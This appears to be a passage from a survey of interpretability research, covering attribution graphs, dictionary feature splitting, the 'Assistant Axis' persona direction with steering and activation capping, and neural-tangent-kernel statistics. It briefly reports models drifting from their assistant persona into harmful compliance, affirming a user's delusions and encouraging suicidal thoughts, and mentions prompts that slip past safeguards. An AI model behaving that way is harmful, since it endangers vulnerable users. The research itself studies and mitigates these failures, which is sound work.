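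A substitute can match the original's behavior through different steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this on a small logical model whose true circuit was known. The cross-layer transcoder turned a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations, and the usual penalty on active features favored this change. Ameisen and colleagues saw a possible case in a language model when they asked for Copenhagen's country. Transcoders for separate layers produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version needed only features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may omit steps that the model takes.

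Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, its graphs also omit what determines where each head attends. When an induction head completes a repeated name such as "Aunt Sally", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes the answer, but not what made the head attend to it. That is the central step of the induction circuit, one of the best-understood circuits in transformers. Similarly, when the model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph may show that it copied the letter but not how it identified B as correct.

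### From single prompts to general laws

The magnet's law holds at every temperature, whereas researchers have to build a new attribution graph for each prompt. A local replacement model takes its error terms and attention patterns from a run of the original model, so it can't predict an answer that the original hasn't already given. The plain replacement model can, but it often gets the answer wrong. Neither replacement model is yet an effective theory of the original, although researchers can use a graph to identify features that such a theory might need. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at five organizations have since replicated and extended the method, but wider use of the method does not make any one graph more general.

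Ameisen and colleagues describe the goal of circuit research as finding interpretable units whose connections hold for all inputs, and acknowledge that attribution graphs are valid only locally. A transcoder does contain some fixed connections, because part of one feature's influence on another passes through the same weights on every prompt. For two-digit addition, these weights form a readable circuit. Features for numbers ending in 5 receive input from features that detect final digits of 6 and 9 or 7 and 8. Because such a rule covers many sums, it is the closest these methods have come to a law stated in terms of features.

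Outside such narrow tasks, the fixed weights are hard to interpret. Millions of features share a limited number of dimensions, so their directions overlap, which produces weights between unrelated features. Even many of the largest positive weights in the 18-layer model connected features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Ameisen and colleagues can filter out most of these by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together. But the resulting connections depend on the sample of text as well as on the model. The filter also misses cases where one feature matters because it keeps another from ever becoming active.

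### Splitting features and the choice of dictionary

An effective theory also needs a settled choice of variables, but larger dictionaries divide features such as "scientist" into more specific ones. This division, called feature splitting, also occurs in cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Features were more specific in larger transcoders.

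A larger dictionary can capture information that a smaller one misses, as well as dividing the smaller one's features, so researchers cannot treat dictionary size as a level of detail. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving features from one dictionary into another. Of the 1,536 features in their second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smallest dictionary generally improved its reconstructions.

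Larger dictionaries have the opposite problem, because some of their features combine simpler ones. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" by perpendicular directions, and an input activates each with strength 1. A dictionary with both features reconstructs the input perfectly with a total activation of 2. A dictionary with a single "blue square" feature, halfway between the two, also reconstructs it perfectly, but with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty on active features therefore favors the combination, even if the model represents color and shape separately.

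Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a large dictionary. It approximated each direction as a combination of about four simpler ones, drawn from a set of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the simpler directions explained only 55% of the variation among the large dictionary's features, which suggests that many features are not just combinations of them.

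Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries, and leave open whether such a list exists. They recommend choosing the size that suits the task.

That may be enough for practical work. Physics also allows different levels of detail, but the renormalization group gives physicists a rule for converting one description into another, and nobody has found a comparable rule for dictionaries. The levels also don't form a strict hierarchy, because a specific feature can replace a general one in some cases. For instance, a feature for American cities may stop responding to New York and Los Angeles once those cities have their own features.

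### Features that curve

Some features may not be single directions. Leask and colleagues mention work by Engels and colleagues in which GPT-2's representations of the days of the week form a circle. As with the numbers in modular addition, the circle needs two dimensions. If Monday is at 0 degrees, Tuesday is at 51.4 and Sunday is at −51.4. Tuesday and Sunday then have the same value, 0.62, along the direction pointing toward Monday, so that value alone doesn't distinguish them.

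A sparse autoencoder can instead give each day its own feature, but the information that Tuesday follows Monday is then in the angles between the feature directions, not in any single feature. A quantity that varies continuously around a circle, such as the time of day, would be even harder to represent with separate features. If only one feature is active at a time, 6 evenly spaced features miss up to 25% of the squared length of a point on the circle, 12 miss up to 6.7%, and 24 miss up to 1.7%. The features could keep splitting indefinitely, although a single angle describes the circle exactly. In such cases, the angle would be a better collective variable than any of the features.

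Greenspan and colleagues count the assumption that features are directions among the limits of sparse autoencoders. This assumption makes the toy model of superposition easy to analyze, but it probably misses nonlinear, hierarchical and context-dependent structure in real data.

### Dictionary size as a scale

One response to these problems, proposed by Greenspan and colleagues, is to look for descriptions that work at a chosen level of detail rather than for indivisible features. Feature splitting would then be an expected result of looking more closely. Ameisen and colleagues make the related suggestion that researchers need dictionaries that contain both broad and specific features. Matryoshka sparse autoencoders are one attempt to build them.

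Greenspan and colleagues distinguish the level of detail a researcher imposes, for example by choosing a dictionary size, from the finest level at which the network has learned structure. A good tool should match the two, since a finer dictionary may produce distinctions that aren't present in the network. They doubt that dictionary size alone is the right scale. A natural scale, if one exists, might combine several quantities, such as the length of the text involved and how strongly different patterns of activation vary.

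The envisioned method would take a set of features, a scale, a behavior to predict and an acceptable error. It would return a smaller set of features, ranked by how much they affect the behavior, and a bound on the effect of everything left out. Current dictionaries provide the ranked set but not the bound.

A rough calculation shows why average accuracy is not enough. If a dictionary misses 21.7% of the squared length of an activation vector, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the missing part is √0.217, or about 0.47, times as long as the vector. Suppose a later part of the model reads a single direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A randomly oriented missing part would typically contribute only about 0.47/√1,000, or 1.5%, of the vector's length. In the worst case, the missing part would point exactly along that direction and contribute 47%. A useful guarantee therefore has to limit both the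 direction and the size of the missing part. The scrambled request for malicious software suggests that the missing part is sometimes far from random.

Greenspan and colleagues propose checking a reduced description by disturbing only the discarded directions and measuring whether the chosen behavior changes by more than the tolerance. Anyone with access to a model's activations could run this test now, but passing it would cover only the disturbances tried, so a worst-case guarantee also needs a mathematical argument. They also mention the danger of what physicists call dangerously irrelevant variables, which shrink with each step of coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behavior. A feature of this kind could look safe to discard but control something important.

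So far, the evidence for this program comes mostly from existing work. Researchers have observed feature splitting, and theorists have derived how some simplified networks rank the patterns in their data by importance. Software can already generate artificial data with a known hierarchy, which could be used to test new tools. Greenspan and colleagues have not yet built the two main products they propose, which are a toy model of coarse-graining, analogous to Elhage and colleagues' model of superposition, and a general tool for extracting features at several scales from real networks. They expect rigorous bounds to hold first in toy models and under restricted conditions. They warn that the guarantees may weaken in real networks and that the tool may need too much computation for the largest models.

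## The Assistant Axis: one direction that tracks a chatbot's persona

Explaining one word of an answer with an attribution graph can take dozens of features, but a single number might describe how a chatbot behaves over a whole conversation. Language models learn from text by many different authors, so they can write as many different characters. Further training makes one character, the helpful AI Assistant, the default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in activation space that measures how close a model is to this default persona.

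### From 275 roles to one axis

Lu and colleagues studied three models with public weights, Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (32 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). They listed 275 roles, such as consultant, reviewer, pirate and ghost, with five instructions for playing each one. Under each instruction, the models answered 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work, for a total of 1,200 answers per role.

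Another language model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the middle-layer activations over all the words of the answers that played it, with separate averages for full and partial performances. This produced 377 to 463 role vectors per model. Averaging over many questions removes most of the differences in subject matter and leaves the differences between characters.

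The models also answered the questions as themselves, without a role. The Assistant Axis is the difference

v = (average for the default Assistant) − (average of the fully played roles).

Suppose a model had only two activations, with the default Assistant at (4, 1) and three roles at (3, 2), (1, 0) and (−1, 1). Subtracting the roles' average, (1, 1), from the default Assistant gives (3, 0), so the axis points along the first coordinate, with unit vector (1, 0). A reply's position on the axis is the dot product of its average activations with this unit vector, which is 4 for the default Assistant and −1 for the third role. Like magnetization, this position is a projection of the microstate onto a reference pattern.

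The definition of the axis singles out the Assistant, but principal component analysis of the role vectors alone finds a similar direction. The first component has a cosine similarity with the axis above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model. The default Assistant lies almost at one end of this component, 3% of the way in from the most extreme role. On the next nine components, it lies much closer to the middle.

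### Compression and agreement between models

The role vectors have thousands of dimensions, but four components account for 70% of the variance among them in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Lu and colleagues call the space that these components span "persona space."

In 18,777 replies from a collection of ordinary chats, the persona components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations. Most of the remaining variance probably reflects the content and grammar of the replies, which a theory of persona could leave out. A variable can be important even if it explains little of the variance, as the induction circuit's component showed.

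Different models have different activation spaces, so nobody can compare their directions coordinate by coordinate. Lu and colleagues instead scored every role on each component and correlated the scores between models:

| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and the other two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.89 | below 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.56 | close to 0 |

Unlike the third component, the first therefore passes a test of invariance across models. It is also the easiest to interpret, with evaluators and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. A theory with one persona variable might apply to all three models, but a more detailed theory would probably need different variables for each.

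The axis also seems to predate the training that creates the Assistant. Lu and colleagues ran the role-playing answers through the version of Gemma without this training. The first component from this version had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the one from the finished model. Both versions processed the same text, which may account for some of the similarity. Steering gives separate evidence, since pushing the earlier version toward the Assistant end made it more likely to describe itself as a therapist or consultant and less likely to mention a religious purpose.

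### Steering as evidence of causation

A model's position on the axis could match its behavior simply because both depend on the prompt. Steering tests for this by keeping the prompt fixed and adding a multiple of the direction to the activations at every word:

h ← h + αv.

If the behavior changes, the added vector must have caused the change.

Lu and colleagues tried this with 50 roles that models normally adopt while still identifying as an AI. When they told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that it was a language model developed in China. When they pushed it away from the Assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. Pushing toward the Assistant end made all three models less likely to comply with harmful requests when a prompt assigned them a harmful character. The models usually still answered, but redirected the conversation toward something harmless.

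The direction controls whether a model leaves the Assistant persona better than which persona replaces it. When pushed away from the Assistant, Qwen mostly took on human identities, Gemma more often took on nonhuman ones, and Llama took on both about equally often. This makes sense because the other end of the axis is an average over hundreds of unrelated characters.

Strong pushes are harder to interpret. They made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose whatever the question, which might reveal something about the axis or might only show how the models respond to activations that don't normally occur. *PersonaManifold* (2026) supports the second explanation, finding that personas lie on a curved surface, so a straight path between two of them can cross regions with no observed personas, where the model becomes incoherent. Where the surface is nearly flat, straight and curved paths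 almost coincide. Small pushes are therefore better evidence of how a model normally works.

### Drift and harmful replies

To see how the position changes during a conversation, Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with other language models playing the user. The three models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted far from it when the user described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature.

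A model's persona may be less stable in longer coding sessions. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, copied the state of a real 9,643-step session at 12 points and asked each copy personal questions, such as its favorite programming language. A model in a fresh chat tends to say that it has no preferences, whereas a model deep in the session might answer "Python". For 17 of 23 models, answers given during the session scored at least 0.3 points lower on a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like style than answers given after meaningless text of the same length. The drop often appeared by the first point measured and did not grow steadily.

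This doesn't directly contradict Lu and colleagues' finding that models stay near the Assistant end of the axis in coding conversations. Ding and colleagues measured the style of answers to personal questions, not activations, and a model could stay near the Assistant end while it writes code but answer such questions differently. It is still unknown whether its position also shifts in long sessions.

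Lu and colleagues tested the link between position along the axis and harm in two-turn conversations. They created 2,750 first turns by combining the 275 roles with ten harmless questions, and followed each with 440 harmful requests. Position during the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful replies in the second, with a coefficient of 0.39 to 0.52. A straight-line fit would explain about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate.

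Much of the remaining variation depends on the character. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful replies, so position on the axis alone cannot predict harm. Position is more informative near the Assistant end, where replies were very rarely harmful, than far from it, where they might or might not be.

### Limiting the drift

A constant push toward the Assistant end could damage a model's abilities, so Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which acts only when the position falls below a threshold τ:

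h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0).

Here v has length 1. In the example with two activations, v is (1, 0). With τ = 3, the state (1, 5) has position 1, so capping moves it to (3, 5). The state (4, 1) has position 4, which is above the threshold, so capping leaves it unchanged.

Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama when prompts assigned the model a harmful character. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary. Performance did not suffer on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose the threshold and layers by comparing many settings on these same kinds of test, so the benefit could be smaller on new ones.

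Capping also changed Qwen's replies in a replayed conversation with a simulated user who had growing delusions. The original replies included "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind," while the capped replies expressed doubt. In another replay, Llama with capping identified suicidal thoughts that its original replies had encouraged.

Lu and colleagues had to cap the position along the axis in several layers at once to get a useful effect, eight of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. This is probably because later layers can recompute the persona from other information, such as earlier words in the conversation. If so, the position in one layer does not determine the position in the next, so the variable is not closed even within a single reply.

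### Does the present position predict the next one?

For whole conversations, the closure test is whether a model's present position and the user's next message are enough to predict its next position. Lu and colleagues measured part of this by predicting the position of each reply from a vector representing the meaning of the user's message, using 15,000 messages for each model. The message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the position had moved since the previous reply.

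Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends mainly on the latest message, not on its previous position. If so, it behaves like the magnetization of a magnet above its critical temperature, which depends on the current external field but not on earlier ones.

However, the two results are also compatible with a long memory. Suppose the position stays near 10 in every coding conversation and near 2 in every emotional one, apart from small random fluctuations. Any message reveals the subject, so it predicts the next position well, but it cannot predict the change, which is only a fluctuation. This would be true whether each message sets the position anew or the position persists. To distinguish these two possibilities, researchers would have to predict the next position from the present position and the message together, then check whether earlier turns improve the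 prediction. Lu and colleagues' regressions used only the message.

One of the paper's case studies suggests that earlier turns matter. A prompt told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its position started far from the Assistant end. Several turns of ordinary requests for explanations brought it back to its normal range. Qwen had always complied with harmful requests before, but it then refused the next one in half of the repeated runs. Without such a prompt, the three models gave harmful answers to at most 4.5% of a different set of harmful questions, so Qwen still seemed more compliant than normal. A transformer computes each reply from the full text of the conversation, so the opening prompt could still affect the answer even when the position is normal.

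The user's messages also depend partly on the model's replies, so they are not a fully independent input. This matters most when the user is another model. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates and tracked the meaning and style of the text. When a model debated a copy of itself, its last replies on different topics fell in a characteristic region, separate from other models' regions. When two different models debated, each moved toward the other's region, but by different amounts. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Ko and Geiping did not measure activations, but their results suggest that a closed theory of such a conversation would need variables for both models.

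### Different axes in different languages

Lu and colleagues worked in English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the construction for Qwen in 31 languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, so the axis hardly depends on which of the original roles and questions researchers use.

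The language matters much more. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili and averaged 0.743. Two separate measurements of the Swahili axis had a similarity of 0.886, so random error explains only part of the difference. Languages with more text on the web generally had axes closer to the English one. Chinese was an exception at 0.62, even though a Chinese company developed Qwen. Yoo and colleagues used machine translation without human checks, which may have affected some of these results.

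Even a similarity of 0.378 is far higher than chance would produce in a space of thousands of dimensions, and the axes have similar effects. In nine languages, pushing strongly toward the Assistant end cut the rate of harmful help from 51% to 23%. When Yoo and colleagues pushed in the opposite direction, a language's own axis raised the rate by only 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis did.

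The thresholds for capping transferred poorly across languages. In English, Qwen's average default state is above the threshold that Lu and colleagues chose, so capping leaves it unchanged. In all 30 other languages it is below the threshold, so capping would alter the model even when it is behaving normally. The law for the position along the axis therefore keeps its general form across languages, but its constants have to be measured again for each one.

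### What the axis combines

Dictionary features suggest that the axis mixes at least two things. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared a small Gemma model's features when it answered as the Assistant, played one of four characters, or wrote a story. The four played characters kept many of the Assistant's features. One of these features, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for each played character. Characters in the stories mostly lacked these features.

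The role-playing characters also had features for what Danilov and colleagues call Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model writes as the character instead of describing it as an Assistant. One such feature was active in 4.3% of Assistant samples, 45% of samples for an English teacher, and at least 97.5% for a janitor, a robot and a dog. In the Assistant setting, the share rose to 23% when the user expressed stress. Increasing the feature's activation moved the model toward the role-playing end of an axis similar to Lu and colleagues', and suppressing it moved the model back.

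A model could therefore move away from the Assistant end by losing Assistant features, becoming immersed, or both, and its position on the axis does not distinguish these cases. In longer emotional conversations, Gemma became immersed immediately, while a small Llama model did so gradually over several turns. Even if both models have the same axis, they may therefore need different laws for how their position on it changes.

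## Variables that are not features: kernel statistics and training paths

Most of the variables considered so far, from Fourier frequencies to the Assistant Axis, describe something a network represents or computes, though the local learning coefficient is an exception. A coarse theory might do without such variables. The essay *Interpretability through two lenses* argues that breaking models into millions of features adds to their complexity, and that researchers should also look for universal regularities like those of thermodynamics. Two lines of research already offer candidate variables that are not features. One summarizes how training examples influence one another, and the other compares the predictions of many networks as they train.

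### The neural tangent kernel

Training a network on one example usually changes its answers to others. The neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a table of these effects. If the network's output for an input x′ should be y′, one small training step on that example changes the output for another input x by about

−η(f(x′) − y′) × K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

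Here ∇f(x) lists how fast the output for x changes with each weight, and K is the kernel.

For example, the model f(x) = wx + b has ∇f(x) = (x, 1), so K(2, 2) = 5 and K(1, 2) = 3. If the output for 2 is too low by 1 and η = 0.1, one training step on 2 raises that output by 0.5 and the output for 1 by 0.3. Training on −1 leaves the output for 1 unchanged because K(1, −1) = 0.

The learning operator a² + w² of the two-weight network is this kernel for a single example. In the 240-neuron network, three of the five averages in each group determine the kernel. In general, the kernel changes during training at a rate that depends on further quantities, which also change. With standard starting weights, the kernel stops changing only in the limit of infinite width. The simplest closed theory of the kernel therefore applies in that limit, where the network no longer learns features.

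### Trace and entropy

For 50,000 training images, the kernel has 2.5 billion entries even if the network has only one output. Researchers therefore summarize it by its eigenvalues. Each eigenvector is a pattern of errors across the examples, and its eigenvalue determines how fast training currently corrects that pattern. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues. The entropy is

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

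where pᵢ is an eigenvalue divided by the trace. The effective rank, e^S, is roughly the number of patterns that training corrects at a substantial rate.

In the example, the kernel for inputs 1 and 2 has eigenvalues of about 6.85 and 0.15, so its trace is 7 and its effective rank is 1.1. For inputs 1 and −1, both eigenvalues are 2, so the trace is 4 and the effective rank is 2.

Tovey, Krippendorf and colleagues proposed the trace and entropy as collective variables in *Towards a Phenomenological Understanding of Neural Networks* (2023). They trained thousands of small networks to recognize handwritten digits or predict cars' fuel efficiency, varying the starting weights and the training data. Networks with a larger trace before training generally reached a lower loss on new data. A higher starting entropy also went with a lower loss in fully connected networks, but not in a convolutional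 network.

The size of the training set also varied and could account for part of this pattern. However, some small sets with a high trace and entropy gave results as good as larger sets. With a different weight initialization, the traces were about a hundred times smaller but the relationships were similar, so the value of the trace has no universal meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the kernel depends on the chosen examples, the current weights and the way the network is parameterized.

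In *Collective variables of neural networks* (2024), Tovey, Krippendorf and colleagues tracked the entropy and the trace through training. In small networks, the entropy fell and stayed low, which they call information compression. In larger ones, it usually fell at first and then rose, which they call structure formation. They also measured five more complex models, including a transformer that labels parts of speech in Ancient Greek, a graph network that predicts properties of molecules, and an agent that plays the video game Pong. The entropy rose over training in all five. The trace generally grew too, although it dipped early in two. With a larger trace, an error of the same size changes the output more, so a trained network may react more strongly to new data than an untrained one.

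The Pong agent is the clearest case of a forecast. After about 1,000 episodes, the entropy and trace of its kernel jumped, only one episode before the agent began to play successfully. This result comes from a single agent. Tovey and colleagues also calculated the kernel from game situations that included some reached at the end of training, so they could not have made this exact measurement during the run.

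### Similar losses, different kernels

Tovey and colleagues suggested that rising entropy marks the onset of deep learning. But later work by members of the same group, *Beyond Scaling Curves* (Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues, 2025), found that the effective rank fell during much of training, although wider networks ended with a higher rank than narrow ones. The two studies' results may differ because the later one followed each network only until its loss on new data was lowest, and used either small datasets or small networks.

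They also compared two ways of improving an image classifier, widening the network and adding data. Both lowered the test loss at about the same rate, roughly halving it for every fourfold increase. The kernels behaved differently:

| Quantity | Wider network, small dataset | More data, small network |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank after training | Rises, then levels off | Falls |
| Trace before training | Rises | Stays the same |
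| Growth of the trace for a given improvement in training loss | Stays the same | Increases |

The trace and effective rank therefore contain information that the loss does not. They can also show when a network is too wide to learn features in the usual way. In very wide networks the kernel hardly changes, so Nikolaou and colleagues measured how much the trace grows during training relative to its starting value. Beyond a certain width, doubling the width reduced this ratio by about 40%. The effective rank leveled off at a similar width in most cases. Nikolaou and colleagues place the transition out of the usual feature learning at about 500 units per layer for two simple datasets and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

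The feed-forward layers of large language models are more than ten times as wide, but they have different architectures and train on far more data, so the threshold may not apply to them. Even in these experiments, the two signs of the transition appeared at clearly different widths in a shallower network trained on CIFAR-10. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that two variables may be too few to describe learning fully.

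Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, add a third, which they call spectral position. For very small training steps, the loss falls at the rate

E × (trace) × P,

where E is the squared size of the current errors (for a squared loss) and P is the spectral position. P is the average of the pᵢ, weighted by how much of the current error lies along each eigenvector. With inputs 1 and 2, suppose the outputs are too low by 0.53 and 0.85. This error lies along the larger eigenvalue, so P is 0.98. If the first output is 0.85 too low and the second 0.53 too high, P is 0.02 and the loss falls 47 times more slowly, even though E is the same.

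P can be calculated from gradients without building the kernel, which made it practical to track in small Llama 2 language models trained on short stories. It fell by orders of magnitude during training and reached lower values in larger models. Nikolaou and colleagues infer that larger models keep learning from weak patterns that smaller ones cannot use. The trace grew when all the layers were trained, which partly offset the fall in P, but stayed constant when only the last layer was trained.

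The formula gives the exact speed of learning at one moment but not how E, the trace and P will change next, so these three variables are not known to be closed. Nikolaou and colleagues have not yet tested P by intervention, though they suggest clamping it during training. Some of this work is part of a University of Stuttgart project, *A theory of collective variables for learning systems*, which runs until April 2027.

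### Many networks, one surface

Another approach tracks a network's predictions instead of its internals. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations. These varied in architecture (fully connected, convolutional and transformer-style), size, training algorithm, learning rate, regularization and random starting weights. They recorded each network at about 70 points in training, which gave 151,407 snapshots.

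Each snapshot assigns probabilities to ten classes for each of 50,000 training images. Since the ten probabilities must add up to 1, a snapshot is a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. To compare two snapshots on one image, Mao and colleagues used the distance

−log Σ √(p_c q_c),

where p_c and q_c are the probabilities the two snapshots give to class c. If one gives two classes 90% and 10% and the other gives them 50% each, the distance is 0.11. They averaged this over all the images, then looked for a few dimensions that would preserve the distances between snapshots.

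| Predictions | Snapshots | Original dimensions | Preserved by 3 dimensions | Preserved by 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 151,407 | 450,000 | 76% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 151,407 | 90,000 | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet, training images | 792 | 49.95 million | 84% | 96% |

The percentages measure "explained stress", which resembles explained variance. The geometry is unusual because one of the first three dimensions for CIFAR-10 subtracts from squared distances instead of adding to them.

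The paths from different configurations ran close together. Architecture affected them most, while changes in learning rate and regularization made little difference. A larger network of the same type followed nearly the same path as a smaller one but moved further along it in the same number of steps. Networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the other networks' paths when they trained on the correct labels. Some snapshots lay far from the surface, but many of those networks later returned to it.

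The surface thus passes several tests of invariance, but it isn't a law of motion, because it shows roughly where a network's predictions will go without showing how fast. Mao and colleagues also measured a network's progress from uniform guessing toward the correct labels. Progress explained 95% of the variation in training error and 88% in test error, though it differed noticeably between some architectures at the same low error.

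### Linear models on a similar surface

Mao and colleagues suggested that the paths agree because different networks learn the same easy images first and the same hard ones last. In *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) found that even linear models trained directly on pixels trace a similar surface. They report that dimensions calculated from the linear models alone preserved distances among all the networks almost as well as the original dimensions did, but did less well when the nonlinear networks were considered separately.

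For a linear model, the kernel depends only on the data and stays constant during training. An error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is multiplied by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1, 0.37 and 0.14, and η = 0.5. After ten steps, 0.1% of the first error remains, 13% of the second and about half of the third. In real images, text and sound, the eigenvalues of the data fall off steeply, so only a few patterns of error change much at any one time. Mao and colleagues show that small starting weights also help keep the training paths low-dimensional.

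The steep fall in eigenvalues can't be the whole explanation, because paths in the 2023 experiments were also low-dimensional on artificial data whose eigenvalues don't fall steeply. Standard starting weights probably contribute, since they make every network begin with nearly uniform predictions. A linear model on raw pixels learns no hidden features, so a path near the surface does not show that a network has learned any.

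The weights themselves do not share such a surface. Mao and colleagues found that a few dimensions could not describe the weights of networks with the same configuration but different random starts. A few dimensions can be enough within a single run. For small networks that grokked, *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) rebuilt the final weights from two to six directions of the training path and kept 95% of the original accuracy. But those directions are computed from the completed run, so they cannot be used to forecast it.

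### What the coarse variables leave out

The trace and entropy of a network's kernel cannot show which rule the network has learned. Suppose two networks are given four photographs: a wolf in snow, a wolf on grass, a husky in snow and a husky on grass. One network's kernel has an entry of 1 for photographs of the same animal and 0 otherwise, and the other's has 1 for photographs with the same background and 0 otherwise. The first network will generalize by animal and the second by background. The full kernels differ, but both have eigenvalues 2, 2, 0 and 0, so both have a trace of 4 and an effective rank of 2.

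Predictions can also fail to show which rule a model has learned. For example, the models that checked the nesting of parentheses and those that counted parentheses would lie at almost the same point in prediction space on their training data.

A few coordinates on the surface also don't determine what a network does on a particular input. Suppose two networks agree on 49,999 of 50,000 images, but on the remaining image one gives 99% to "cat" and 1% to "dog", while the other does the reverse. The average distance between them is 0.00003, compared with about 0.1 between typical convolutional networks at the same stage of training. Similarly, a commenter on *Interpretability through two lenses* argues that a variable averaged over millions of parameters is unlikely to reveal a short rhyme that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Features are better suited to such cases, at least when the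 relevant ones are known.

### Features from the kernel, or the kernel from features

If only the last layer of a network is trained, the kernel is the dot product of the hidden activations for two inputs, so anyone who knows how the features make up those activations can calculate it. When earlier layers train too, the kernel also depends on how their weights affect the output, so the feature values are not enough to calculate it.

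Recovering the features from the kernel is ambiguous even in the simple case. Suppose two inputs have the feature values (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), but all the dot products, and therefore the kernel, stay the same. The kernel alone doesn't determine which directions are the features, just as the eigenvectors of a Hopfield network don't separate its stored patterns. An additional assumption could resolve the ambiguity, such as the one behind sparse autoencoders that few features are active at once.

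Some researchers are trying to connect the two kinds of variable. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) uses the kernel to look for features. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) uses a variable closer to features, an entropy calculated from the activations of the last hidden layer, to try to predict grokking. This entropy is 1 if the activations vary equally in every direction and 0 if they vary in only one.

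Nikolaou and colleagues ask whether the kernel's eigenvectors correspond to levels of structure in language, such as words and sentences. If they do, researchers might be able to tell when a model starts and finishes learning each level. Doing so would require inputs whose errors lie along a single eigenvector. Nobody yet knows how to construct such inputs without calculating the eigenvectors of the full kernel, which is impractical for large models.

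## What the cases share, where they differ and whether they extend

The candidate variables so far are of seven kinds, ranging from the overlaps of solvable networks to statistics of kernels and training paths. They differ in where they come from and in how they perform on tests of closure, intervention and invariance.

| Case | Variables | How many | Who chose them, and how | Closure | Intervention | Invariance | Behavior predicted |
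|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable networks | Overlaps with memories or a teacher; mode strengths | One per memory; 15 in the student-teacher example; at most 32 modes | Theorists, from patterns known in advance | Exact for large networks or suitable starting weights | Follows from the equations | Network size doesn't matter; activation function does | Recall, error, order of learning |
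| Modular addition | Strengths of Fourier frequencies | Five in the best-studied transformer | Researchers, by reverse-engineering; theorists derived them later | Only in simplified models | Erasing a key frequency raises the loss | Two circuits share the frequencies; many deeper networks lack clear circles | Answers, and how the data needed grows with p |
| Induction heads | Strengths of three parts of the circuit | 3, out of 19 | Theorists, from symmetry; experiments picked the three | Exact for the 19, close for the three | Training only the three gives nearly the same result | Vector length doesn't matter; the context-length law fails on natural text | When the circuit forms |
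| Susceptibilities | Responses of attention heads to data | 16 heads, in a few combinations | The architecture supplies the heads; a statistical method groups them | Not shown | Retraining on chosen data blocks or strengthens the circuit | Same grouping in four training runs | Direction of change when the data change |
| Dictionary features and circuit graphs | Feature values | 235 active per token, out of 30 million, in Claude 3.5 Haiku | An auxiliary network, at a size researchers set | Approximate; errors build up across layers | Often changes answers as expected | Features depend on dictionary size, graphs on the prompt | The next token |
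| Assistant Axis | Position along one direction | 1 | Researchers, by comparing the Assistant with other roles | Not shown; probably fails between layers | Steering changes the persona | Similar in three models; thresholds vary by language | Closeness to the default persona; harm only in part |
| Kernel statistics and training paths | Trace, effective rank, spectral position; coordinates of predictions | 2 or 3 statistics; 3 to 50 coordinates | Researchers, from general mathematics | Not shown | Not tested | Similar paths across architectures; kernel trends vary | Current speed of learning; rough course of training |

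In most of these cases, researchers have influenced the network by intervening on the quantities they identified. Exact closure, where the future values of those quantities can be predicted from the quantities alone, is rare.

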